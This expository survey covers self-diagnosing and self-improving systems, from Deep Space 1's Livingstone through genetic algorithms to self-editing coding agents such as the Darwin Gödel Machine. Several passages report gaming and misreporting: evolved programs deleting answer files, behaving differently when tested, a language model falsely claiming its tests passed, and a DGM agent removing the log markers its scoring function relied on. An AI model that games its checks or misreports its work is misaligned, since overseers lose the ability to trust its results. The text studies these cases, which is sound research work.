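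*A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* describes an earlier trial in which Livingstone and its companion programs steered a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn despite half a dozen or more failures. Some of these were unanticipated bugs in the simulator.

During the flight, engineers simulated failures by feeding false readings to the software. JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, reported in its announcement *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that on 17 May the camera appeared to be stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would use. On 21 May an electronics unit appeared to fail, and the software restored it by reactivating it.

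*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the experiment met all its objectives. The simulated failures were good evidence that Livingstone could reason correctly from its model, but weaker evidence that the model covered the faults a spacecraft would really develop, because the engineers had chosen failures that the model could represent.

### What sensors cannot settle

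A surprising reading can come from a faulty part or a faulty sensor. Suppose the software commands a switch to turn off, but the switch's position sensor still reads "on". If the switch and the sensor each fail once in a thousand cases, the two explanations are equally likely. Repeating the reading does not help tell them apart if the sensor is stuck.

A second sensor can show whether the switch or its position sensor is more likely to have failed. Suppose a current sensor on the same line reads zero, although current would flow if the switch were on. A stuck switch would explain the readings only if the current sensor had also failed. If the faults are independent, the chance of both is about one in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a stuck position sensor. Livingstone can make this comparison because its model treats sensors as components that can fail. JPL reports that in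 one of the flight tests, Remote Agent correctly traced a fault to a sensor rather than to the device it measured. However, the calculation is wrong if one fault can affect both sensors, for example because they share a circuit board.

Different faults in the same part can also produce the same reading. In the example with two legs, a weak motor might raise the right side of the body by 5 cm, just as a shortened leg would. A joint sensor could tell these faults apart by showing whether the motor had reached its commanded angle. Without one, the robot would need another test or a repair that works for both. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that a camera watching a walking robot may not show whether a foot is touching the ground, which determines what moving that leg will do. They suggest adding touch sensors.

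A system benefits from keeping several explanations open until more evidence arrives. The 1999 version of Livingstone tracked only one, but its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several, according to Tech Briefs. Candidate explanations can still agree and all be wrong. After the damage, the Cornell program could change the lengths of the limbs in its candidate models but not their arrangement. If a leg had twisted sideways, no candidate could have represented the fault, and the search would have returned whichever wrong lengths best fitted the readings.

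Livingstone partly handles faults that nobody modelled by giving every component that can fail an "unknown" mode, which is compatible with any behaviour. The program can therefore diagnose a part as failed without identifying how it failed. This is enough for a system that only needs to detect that it has left its approved operating range, but not for one that has to design a repair, because the unknown mode does not predict how the part will behave.

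Two real faults occurred during the Deep Space 1 experiment, neither in a component that Livingstone modelled. On 18 May, Remote Agent failed to turn off the engine. Nayak and colleagues traced the problem to two processes in Remote Agent's plan-execution code, each waiting for the other. This deadlock had never occurred in ground tests, despite thousands of opportunities. Engineers on Earth had to find the cause because Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the software that Livingstone was part of.

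In the second run, a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent. The software's estimate of that state was then wrong, although this caused no harm. Bernard and colleagues note that resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented the problem. Without repeated readings, a lost message can look the same as no change.

Test movements take time and can wear the robot. The Cornell robot made only 16 in each run, but Hu and colleagues used thousands of arm positions to train their first model, and Li and colleagues ran each robot for hours. Soft materials gradually weaken as they bend and recover, so training may change the body that the model is supposed to describe.

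Precautions can reduce the risk of damage but can also make the evidence harder to interpret. Li and colleagues chose a safe range for each command by hand before the random movements began. Hu and colleagues' arm stopped moving in a given direction if a joint took more than a second to reach its target. The program treated the delay as a collision, but a worn motor could cause the same delay.

On a spacecraft, a test or repair can disturb parts that were working. On Deep Space 1, the mechanisms that pointed the engine and the solar panels shared an electronics board. Restarting the board could fix a communication fault in the engine's mechanism, but the spacecraft would temporarily lose control of its solar panels. The software needed a model of both mechanisms to choose that repair safely, even if only one had failed.

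## Designing changes with genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm can design a change without an explanation of why it should work. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one and builds new candidates from those that score well. Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, credits the method to John Holland, who developed it at the University of Michigan in the 1960s to study how adaptation works in nature rather than to solve particular engineering problems.

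### The algorithm

A designer makes two choices before the search begins, and the algorithm then repeats four operations:

1. Encoding. The designer decides how a string of symbols, usually 0s and 1s, represents a design. For a robot, eight of the bits might set the speed of one motor.
2. Fitness function. The designer supplies a rule that gives every candidate a score, such as the distance a robot walks. The algorithm creates a random population and scores it.
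3. Selection. The algorithm picks pairs of parents at random, with better odds for candidates with higher scores. It can pick the same candidate more than once.
4. Crossover. It cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the pieces after the cut, which gives two offspring. Some pairs skip this step, and their offspring start as exact copies.
5. Mutation. It flips each bit of the offspring with a small probability, often about one in a thousand.
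6. Replacement. The offspring take the place of the old population, and the algorithm scores them and returns to selection.

A generation is one pass through selection, crossover, mutation and replacement. According to Mitchell, a run usually lasts 50 to 500 or more generations.

### One generation by hand

Mitchell works through a generation with four strings of eight bits. The score is the number of 1s in the string, so the best possible design is 11111111. Each string's chance of selection is its share of the total score, which is 12:

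| String | Score | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | 17% |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 50% |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 8% |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | 25% |

Suppose the draws give B and D as one pair of parents and B and C as the other. A has bad luck and leaves no offspring. B and D cross over after the first bit, so one child gets the first bit of B and the last seven of D (10110100), and the other gets the reverse (01101110). B and C skip crossover. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of the first child and the first bit of the copy of B:

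| New string | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10110000 | B and D, mutated | 3 |
| 01101110 | D and B | 5 |
| 00100000 | Copy of C | 1 |
| 01101110 | Copy of B, mutated | 5 |

The average score rises from 3 to 3.5, although the population loses its best string. The whole gain comes from selection, since the four chosen parents have a total score of 16, up from 12 in the original population. Crossover only moves their 1s around, which leaves the total unchanged, and both mutations happen to turn a 1 into a 0, which lowers it to 14.

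However, selection and crossover alone could never produce 11111111, because all four original strings end in 0. A mutation has to supply the last 1, which takes 250 generations on average with four strings and a flip rate of one in a thousand. This is partly why practical populations are larger.

The procedure doesn't depend on what the bits mean. The same steps would run if the bits set a robot's motors and the score were a distance in metres. The method needs an encoding, a way to run each candidate and a score. It doesn't require an explanation of why a design works, nor does it produce one. A system that redesigns itself this way must be able to write to the part it is changing, but it doesn't need a self-model to propose a change.

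### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, applied a genetic algorithm to a reconfigurable chip, whose memory determines what each logic cell does and which neighbours it connects to. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

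Thompson used a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell, and the population held 50 designs. The best design of each generation passed unchanged into the next, which prevented the kind of loss in Mitchell's example. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any setting.

To score a design, a computer loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and compared the average output voltage for the two frequencies. Thompson had to put some knowledge of the problem into this score. His earlier experiments failed because he had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which did not register small improvements. He also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would get zero.

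The best of the 50 random designs produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied the input tone. By about generation 4,100 it made no errors that Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, and he stopped the run at generation 5,000.

Thompson then held cells at a constant output, one after another, to find which ones the circuit needed. The working part had only 32 cells. Some cells with no connected path to the output were also necessary, because performance fell when he held them constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic effects. The chip's makers intended the cells to act as digital switches, but selection had favoured any physical behaviour of the transistors that improved the circuit's performance.

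When Thompson loaded the same design onto a different region of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also performed worse on another chip of the same model. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range of the run, but began to make errors when he heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. These failures were fairly easy to repair. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. A system that can keep testing and searching can recover from a change of conditions without understanding its design, but it cannot predict which changes will cause trouble.

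### A radio nobody asked for

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal on its own. The parts were ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, with no capacitors to set the timing. Transistor networks almost never oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded stronger output, even if it was only noise, to give the search a starting point.

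Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They had become radio receivers, with the tracks on the printed circuit board serving as the aerial. They amplified signals from computers in the laboratory, and those signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that scoring took.

Even some of the successful oscillators depended on their surroundings. Several stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. When the researchers replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency shifted by as much as 30%. A simulation did not oscillate, even though it included all the stray electrical effects the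 researchers expected.

In both laboratories, people and computers had a perfect self-description of each circuit, down to every switch setting, but no self-model that could predict the circuit's behavior elsewhere. Bird and Layzell note that restricting the search to conventional designs would make the results easier to understand but exclude unusual solutions. Thompson instead proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on one chip's quirks would score badly. The test could not cover every combination of conditions, so he did not consider success certain.

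### What the trials cost

The time a run takes is roughly the population size times the number of generations times the length of one trial. For Thompson's circuit, with trials of five seconds, this gives

$$50 \times 5{,}000 \times 5\ \text{s} = 1{,}250{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 14.5\ \text{days},$$

which fits the two to three weeks he reported. The run required no human attention and caused the chip no harm.

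A walking robot could not easily do the same. If each trial took 20 seconds of walking and 10 seconds to return to the start, 250,000 trials would take 87 days without a break, and the legs would probably wear out first. A simulation that needed a hundredth of a second per trial would finish in about 42 minutes on one processor. But a robot that simulates its own body has a self-model. The genetic algorithm doesn't require one in principle, but a physical machine can seldom run enough trials without one. Programs have an advantage because a computer can run thousands of copies and discard the failures.

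A simulation also brings its own errors into the search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving a controller to stop aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle stop. In another, a simulator calculated the movement of small soft-bodied creatures in coarser steps to save time. Tiny creatures evolved whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them along at speed.

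Testing on real hardware avoids these errors, but as the evolved radio shows, the results may depend on incidental conditions in the laboratory. Cully and colleagues combined the two approaches for their walking robot, running millions of simulated trials in advance and a handful of physical ones after it was damaged.

### When the score is wrong

A genetic algorithm favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the designer would call it an improvement. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which scored nearly ten times higher than before by toppling over and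 swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

Software offers more direct shortcuts. GenProg, which repairs faulty code by evolution, scores candidates by how many tests they pass. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave the whole population full marks. This required only write access to part of the evaluator and a scoring rule that treated missing answers as correct. The candidate had no representation of the test or of itself.

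Selection can also produce designs that behave differently during a test, as a case reported by Charles Ofria shows. Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but programs evolved to use their speed-raising behavior only some of the time, so some of them passed. He finally succeeded by measuring copying speed in the normal environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

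The available remedies work, but each has gaps:

- Patching the score after someone has watched the results. This eventually gave GenProg's users properly repaired programs, but it requires a person to recognise the trick, and Krcah's patch opened the way to a new one.
- Randomising the test. In an experiment on learning, simulated animals always met food and poison in strict alternation, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and simply alternated between eating and not eating. Shuffling the order solved the problem. For Ofria, random inputs helped but were not enough.
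- Scoring on a held-out test. This can expose a design that fits only the cases it evolved on. It cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing, since a tall tower would count as an excellent jumper in any number of new trials.
- Asking an expert. Evolved maps of underground rock scored very highly on a standard geological measure, but an expert who examined them rejected them as chaotic and unnatural. Experts often don't think to rule out such absurd solutions beforehand, so someone has to look at the results.

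Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions to a call for surprising results, so the collection cannot show how often exploitation happens. However, they think the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

### Search that changes its own procedure

In the examples so far, a person fixed the mutation rate and the rules for making offspring. Evolution strategies, a related method that Ingo Rechenberg introduced in the 1960s for designing devices such as airfoils, can adjust the size of their own mutations. A design is a list of ordinary numbers, and in the self-adapting versions each candidate also carries a step size, $\sigma$, which sets how large its random changes tend to be. For a design with one number, $x$, an offspring gets

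$$\sigma' = \sigma\, e^{\tau z_0}, \qquad x' = x + \sigma' z_1.$$

Here $z_0$ and $z_1$ are fresh random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\tau$ is a constant that limits how fast the step size can change. The step size mutates first, and its new value determines how far the design moves. The evaluator scores only the design, so a step size spreads through the population if it tends to produce designs that survive.

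Suppose the best setting for a motor is 100 units away from the present one, and the algorithm keeps only improvements. With a step size of 30, an average trial brings the setting 12 units closer, compared with 0.4 units for a step size of 1. Once the setting is only 1 unit from the best value, a step size of 30 overshoots so often that only 3% of trials improve the setting, compared with 48% for a step size of 1. Self-adaptation can adjust the step size as the search progresses, without anyone knowing the distance to the best value. However, because small steps rarely do much harm, they may become dominant while the search is still far from a good design.

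The computer scientist Lee Spector has tried to let the whole method of producing offspring evolve. In *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (2010), he argued that researchers have "very little clue" about the best way to generate offspring when the evolving designs are programs, and that nature's reproductive methods evolved too. In autoconstructive evolution, each program attempts the problem and builds its own children. Spector and Robinson presented an early system, Pushpop, in *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language*. It could solve only fairly simple problems, such as recovering the formula $5x^2 + x - 2$ from examples.

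A later system, AutoDoG, selects two parents and runs one of them with the code of both available as data. *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) lists instructions the running parent can use to copy, delete, duplicate or randomise pieces of that code, and the result is the child. The running parent therefore has a complete self-description to work from, like the programs in Kleene's theorem, but no way to predict how well the child will perform.

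AutoDoG has to forbid exact copying, because a reasonably good program that cloned itself would soon fill the population and evolution would stop. It runs each new program to make several trial children, which must differ from the program and from one another, and not all by the same amount. If the program fails this check, AutoDoG tries a random one in its place. The evolving programs cannot rewrite the check, the test problems or the selection of parents.

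Spector and colleagues tested AutoDoG by having it evolve a program that replaces every space in a text with a line break and counts the remaining characters. AutoDoG found a general solution in about 5 to 10% of runs, compared with about 50% for the best earlier work. In one successful run, the differences between parents and offspring varied far more than in an ordinary run, and groups of programs appeared that consistently lengthened or shortened their offspring. The researchers took this as a sign that the methods of reproduction were themselves evolving, but called the evidence anecdotal. They also did not know which of AutoDoG's features made it succeed. A year later, Spector (2017) described the approach in a lecture slide as "harder and less successful" than ordinary genetic programming, though perhaps with greater potential.

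## Coding agents that rewrite their own program

Unlike Spector's evolving programs, a coding agent can edit itself deliberately. The language model inside it can read the agent's source files, suggest why a task went wrong and write a fix. But the fix may not work, so most such systems still rely on tests.

The influential Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a coding test because they considered such proofs impossible in practice. For example, even a new tool that seems certain to help a coding agent can suit one project and confuse the agent in another.

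### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM starts with a single simple agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then has five steps:

1. Choose a parent. The DGM keeps an archive of agents and picks one at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. Diagnose. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's source code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted solution and the test results. The model proposes one general improvement and describes it as a feature request, like those that software engineers receive.
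3. Edit. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Admit. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the first step, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight,

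$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and has four such offspring, while another solves 40% and has none. Their weights are 0.10 and 0.27, so the untried agent is nearly three times as likely to become a parent, despite its lower score.

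This rule keeps the search from concentrating on the current best agent. In the main experiment, two of the eventual winner's ancestors scored below their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming tasks in several languages. To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers also ran versions with one part removed:

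| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit weakened every later agent, and scores hardly rose. Self-editing had a smaller effect: the SWE-bench score rose by 30 points with the full DGM and by 19 when the starting agent made every edit. The 11-point difference may partly reflect spending, since a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and a run without self-editing about $10,000. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run. On Polyglot, three runs gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%.

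The successful edits were ordinary software engineering. The starting agent could only view or overwrite whole files. One descendant added a command that replaces a specific piece of text and makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once. It also wrote five tests for the command. Other edits had the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt.

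Some of these improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot (30.7%). When the SWE-bench agent ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent on the same model. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 36.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely more than the starting agent (35.6%). Many of its edits may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

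The benchmarks have also drawn criticism. The DGM used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked were solvable. Zhang and colleagues thought that models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks in training. OpenAI, which published the subset, confirmed this for some frontier models in a February 2026 audit. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed. These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less for the DGM's improvement because the starting agent and its descendants used the same model and faced the same tests.

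Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, warn that repeated selection on a fixed set of tasks may favour edits that suit those tasks. The Polyglot results are consistent with a mild effect of this kind, since the winning agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

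The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't change the diagnosis step that determines what they try to improve. The design also assumes that an agent gets better at editing itself as it gets better at its tasks. This is plausible for coding tasks, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become a better programmer.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed diagnosis. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. It has access to all earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds remaining. The full system, DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive and its method of choosing parents.

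On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM-H improved from 8.4% to 26.7%. This gain was similar to the DGM's, although DGM-H's improvement procedure was not designed for coding. The researchers also tested DGM-H on two other kinds of task. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.

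The scores below are medians of five runs, except for the starting agent:

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a diagnosis step adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H, with the first meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |

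The rise in the paper-review score from 0 to 0.710 overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to do so. An existing AI reviewer, which scored 0.630, is a more informative baseline. DGM-H also scored higher than the hand-adapted DGM on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. An editable procedure therefore did about as well as one that people had tailored to each task, without requiring that work. On the robot task, the robot almost always learned to jump with DGM-H's rewards, whereas with those of the hand-adapted DGM it often learned only to stand tall.

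### Tools for self-measurement

Without specific instructions to do so, the meta agents wrote tools for measuring their own progress. One calculated the success rate in recent evaluations and added it to the meta agent's instructions. Another recorded every generation's score and compared recent averages with older ones. A third checked for reviewers that gave nearly every paper the same verdict. It flagged one that accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, the reviewer's accuracy rose to 63%.

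The agents also kept notes. In one entry, they recorded that generation 55 had the best accuracy but was too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. In another, they blamed a later drop in accuracy on words such as "fair" in the reviewer's instructions, which they said had made it too lenient. That explanation was a guess, because several things had changed at once. But the notes and scores gave the meta agent information about whether its edits were working, which the walking robot from Cornell never had.

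To test whether such improvements transferred, the researchers gave the meta agents a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Each meta agent stayed fixed while it produced new task agents for 50 rounds. The original meta agent made no progress, with a median score of 0. Meta agents from the earlier DGM-H runs produced graders with a median score of 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the same gain (0.620), while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. Most of the benefit therefore came from a better way of making edits rather than from skills learned on the earlier tasks.

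The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs in which the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, systems that started with a transferred agent reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience with self-improvement made progress faster but had little effect on final performance.

In a further experiment, DGM-H could rewrite its rule for choosing parents, which began as a random draw. The agents devised rules that balanced high scores against untried candidates, much like the DGM's rule. The average test score with the agents' rules was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

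### What later systems let the agent see

Other successors of the DGM differ in when they edit or how they search. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, Gödel Agent changes its own code while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools while working on a software problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, so the search can explore a mediocre agent further if its descendants do well.

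Some recent systems change the information an agent has when it plans an edit. The DGM and HGM base each edit on a single failed run. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that this makes it hard to tell a lasting weakness from an accident. Their system, MGM, adds two kinds of comparison. It can show an agent two of its own runs on different tasks, so it can look for a common cause. It can also show the agent how another agent, from a different line of descent, handled the same task. The first agent then tries to work out what the other did better and builds its own version instead of copying the code.

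Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified model in which each task requires several capabilities, and one missing capability causes failure. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

$$p = s \times q,$$

where $q$ is the share of suspected capabilities that are really faulty, and $s$ is the chance of a successful repair once the agent has picked a faulty one. Suppose an agent fails a task that requires five capabilities, one of which is missing. If $s$ is 0.6, an edit based on that failure alone has a 12% chance of working. If the agent fails another task for the same reason, and the two tasks have only two capabilities in common, the chance rises to 30%. This argument assumes that the agent interprets the comparison correctly. If the two failures had different causes, it would look in the wrong place.

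In the main Polyglot experiment, MGM's edits raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small language model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the same scaffold, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9%. Liu and colleagues report that MGM did better than systems that learn from one run at a time. But the comparisons may not account for the whole rise to 93.3%, because MGM also uses HGM's search method and sometimes bases its edits on a single run.

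### Editing without task scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) gives agents records of earlier self-edits instead of benchmark results. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, the tools it used, what happened and the resulting code changes. Two agents work in parallel for ten generations. One looks for missing abilities, and the other tries to improve how it responds when something goes wrong. Each reads both agents' records from the previous generation. They can test whether their edits work as intended, but they see no benchmark tasks or scores until the search ends.

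The researchers tested SelfSearch with models from the GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 families on three benchmarks. In all six combinations of model family and benchmark, the two final agents scored higher on average than the starting agent. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, where one GPT agent improved from 43.8% to 55.1%. Results for individual agents were less consistent. One DeepSeek agent dropped slightly on SWE-bench Multilingual, from 68.3% to 66.7%, and the search could not detect the decline because it used no scores.

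The researchers also removed the records to see whether they mattered, and tested the resulting agents on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| No records of earlier edits | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The full version did best with both models, but its lead over the version without records was about three tasks out of 120, which could be due to chance. With GPT, much of the later editing also went into tools for reading the records, such as filters and a way to match each action with its result. These tools make self-inspection easier, but their use for ordinary programming is less obvious.

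ELITE, a system described by Ren, Rong and colleagues, also doesn't use records of completed tasks. At the start of each generation, the agent reads its own source code and a short history of earlier edits, then proposes several improvements. It implements each one in a separate copy of the same parent. It then compares the copies to work out which changes fit together, which do the same job and which conflict, and writes a single successor that combines the compatible changes. Automatic checks test whether the code runs, its tools respond and the edit stays within permitted limits. If the successor fails these checks, the parent remains in place.

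On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%, but they took 3.2 to 8.8 times as long as ELITE because they had to test each new agent on tasks. Without the checks for working code, ELITE's performance collapsed.

### Whether more self-information helped

Each system gives the agent, or the model that diagnoses its failures, different information for planning an edit:

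| System | Information for planning an edit | Do task results guide the search? |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Source code and one failed run | Yes |
| DGM-H | Source code, all earlier agents and results, and its own notes | Yes |
| MGM | One run, or two runs to compare | Yes |
| SelfSearch | Source code and records of recent self-edits | No |
| ELITE | Source code, a history of edits and several trial versions | No |

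The systems used different models, tasks and starting agents, so their final scores don't show which information is best. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they don't show that an agent with more information about itself consistently makes better edits. ELITE had no access to its agents' performance results, yet it finished within about two tasks of the DGM and HGM. SelfSearch's records had at most a small effect. The strongest evidence for self-information comes from DGM-H, whose transferred meta agents could track performance and keep notes, but nobody tested how much of their advantage came from those tools.

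One likely reason is that many useful edits are standard practice. SelfSearch started from a modified version of the DGM's first agent, and with GPT it added exact text replacement and partial file viewing within two generations. The DGM had made the same two changes using benchmark results. A language model may suggest them without evidence from the agent's own failures, because human programmers use similar tools. Its training supplies good candidates in advance, as the map of gaits did for Cully and colleagues' robot.

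Once an agent has made these standard improvements, it may need more specific information to find its remaining weaknesses. MGM's comparisons could help because they narrow down the possible causes of a failure. Even then, the agent needs some kind of test. ELITE did not need task scores, but it still had to check that its successor worked.

### Defeating the check

The clearest case of cheating comes from a side experiment with the DGM. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had noticed that in long sessions the language model sometimes falsely reported using a tool, writing that it had run tests and that all had passed when it had run nothing. The researchers set the DGM the goal of stopping this.

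The agent's program added special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. A scoring function searched the model's own writing for these markers, because they would appear there if the model was imitating the log. The agents could not see this function and were instructed not to change the markers.

One agent made real progress by removing some of the invented results from its output, and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its line of descent, but it did so by removing the log markers that the scoring function relied on, and the model could still invent test results.

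The researchers saw less cheating when they hid the scoring function from agents, but the agent could still change the log on which the score depended. The evolved program that deleted its answer files had exploited a similar gap. SelfSearch prevents log tampering by recording the agent's actions with software that the agent can't edit.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes from the DGM's main experiments by hand and found no similar cheating. The model that diagnosed failures could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have suggested edits that contained the answers. The improvement on other benchmarks also suggests that it did not, since memorised answers to SWE-bench problems would not help with Polyglot. For DGM-H, the researchers kept the final test tasks out of the agents' reach. They note that this prevents the agents from seeing the answers but not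 from exploiting weaknesses in the practice tasks.

### The unchanged language model

In most systems of this kind, including all five in the table, the agent rewrites its scaffold while the language model's weights stay fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future DGM could rewrite the program that trains its model, but did not attempt this because training takes so much computation.

A better scaffold can still make a large difference, as MGM's results with a small model show, because it gives the model better tools, more attempts and access to its own notes. Some of these advantages may shrink as models improve, since newer models need less elaborate scaffolds for current coding benchmarks. In DGM-H's experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the researchers think the fixed tasks and scores may be the cause.

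The unchanged weights also limit self-editing, because the same model often does the tasks, diagnoses the failures and writes the edits. If it consistently overlooks a certain kind of mistake, it may overlook that mistake in its own code too. An agent can rewrite its instructions to look for such errors, but only after it recognises the problem or a test exposes it.

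## What a language model can report about its own workings

A language model can produce a convincing account of its own workings whether or not the account is true, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. An accurate account would be useful. It might make many experiments unnecessary, for example by explaining why the model fails at a task, and reading the model's weights reveals little about what they do.

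### Where an accurate report can come from

A model can give a correct answer about itself for three reasons:

- It learned the fact in training. A model can correctly answer that it is a language model because its developers trained it to, without inspecting anything.
- It inferred the fact from its own output. A model can reread its earlier answers and draw conclusions from them, as any other reader could.
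- It has access to its present internal state. The answer then depends on the hidden state, the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given piece of input. If an outside observer could not get the same information from the text, researchers call this privileged access.

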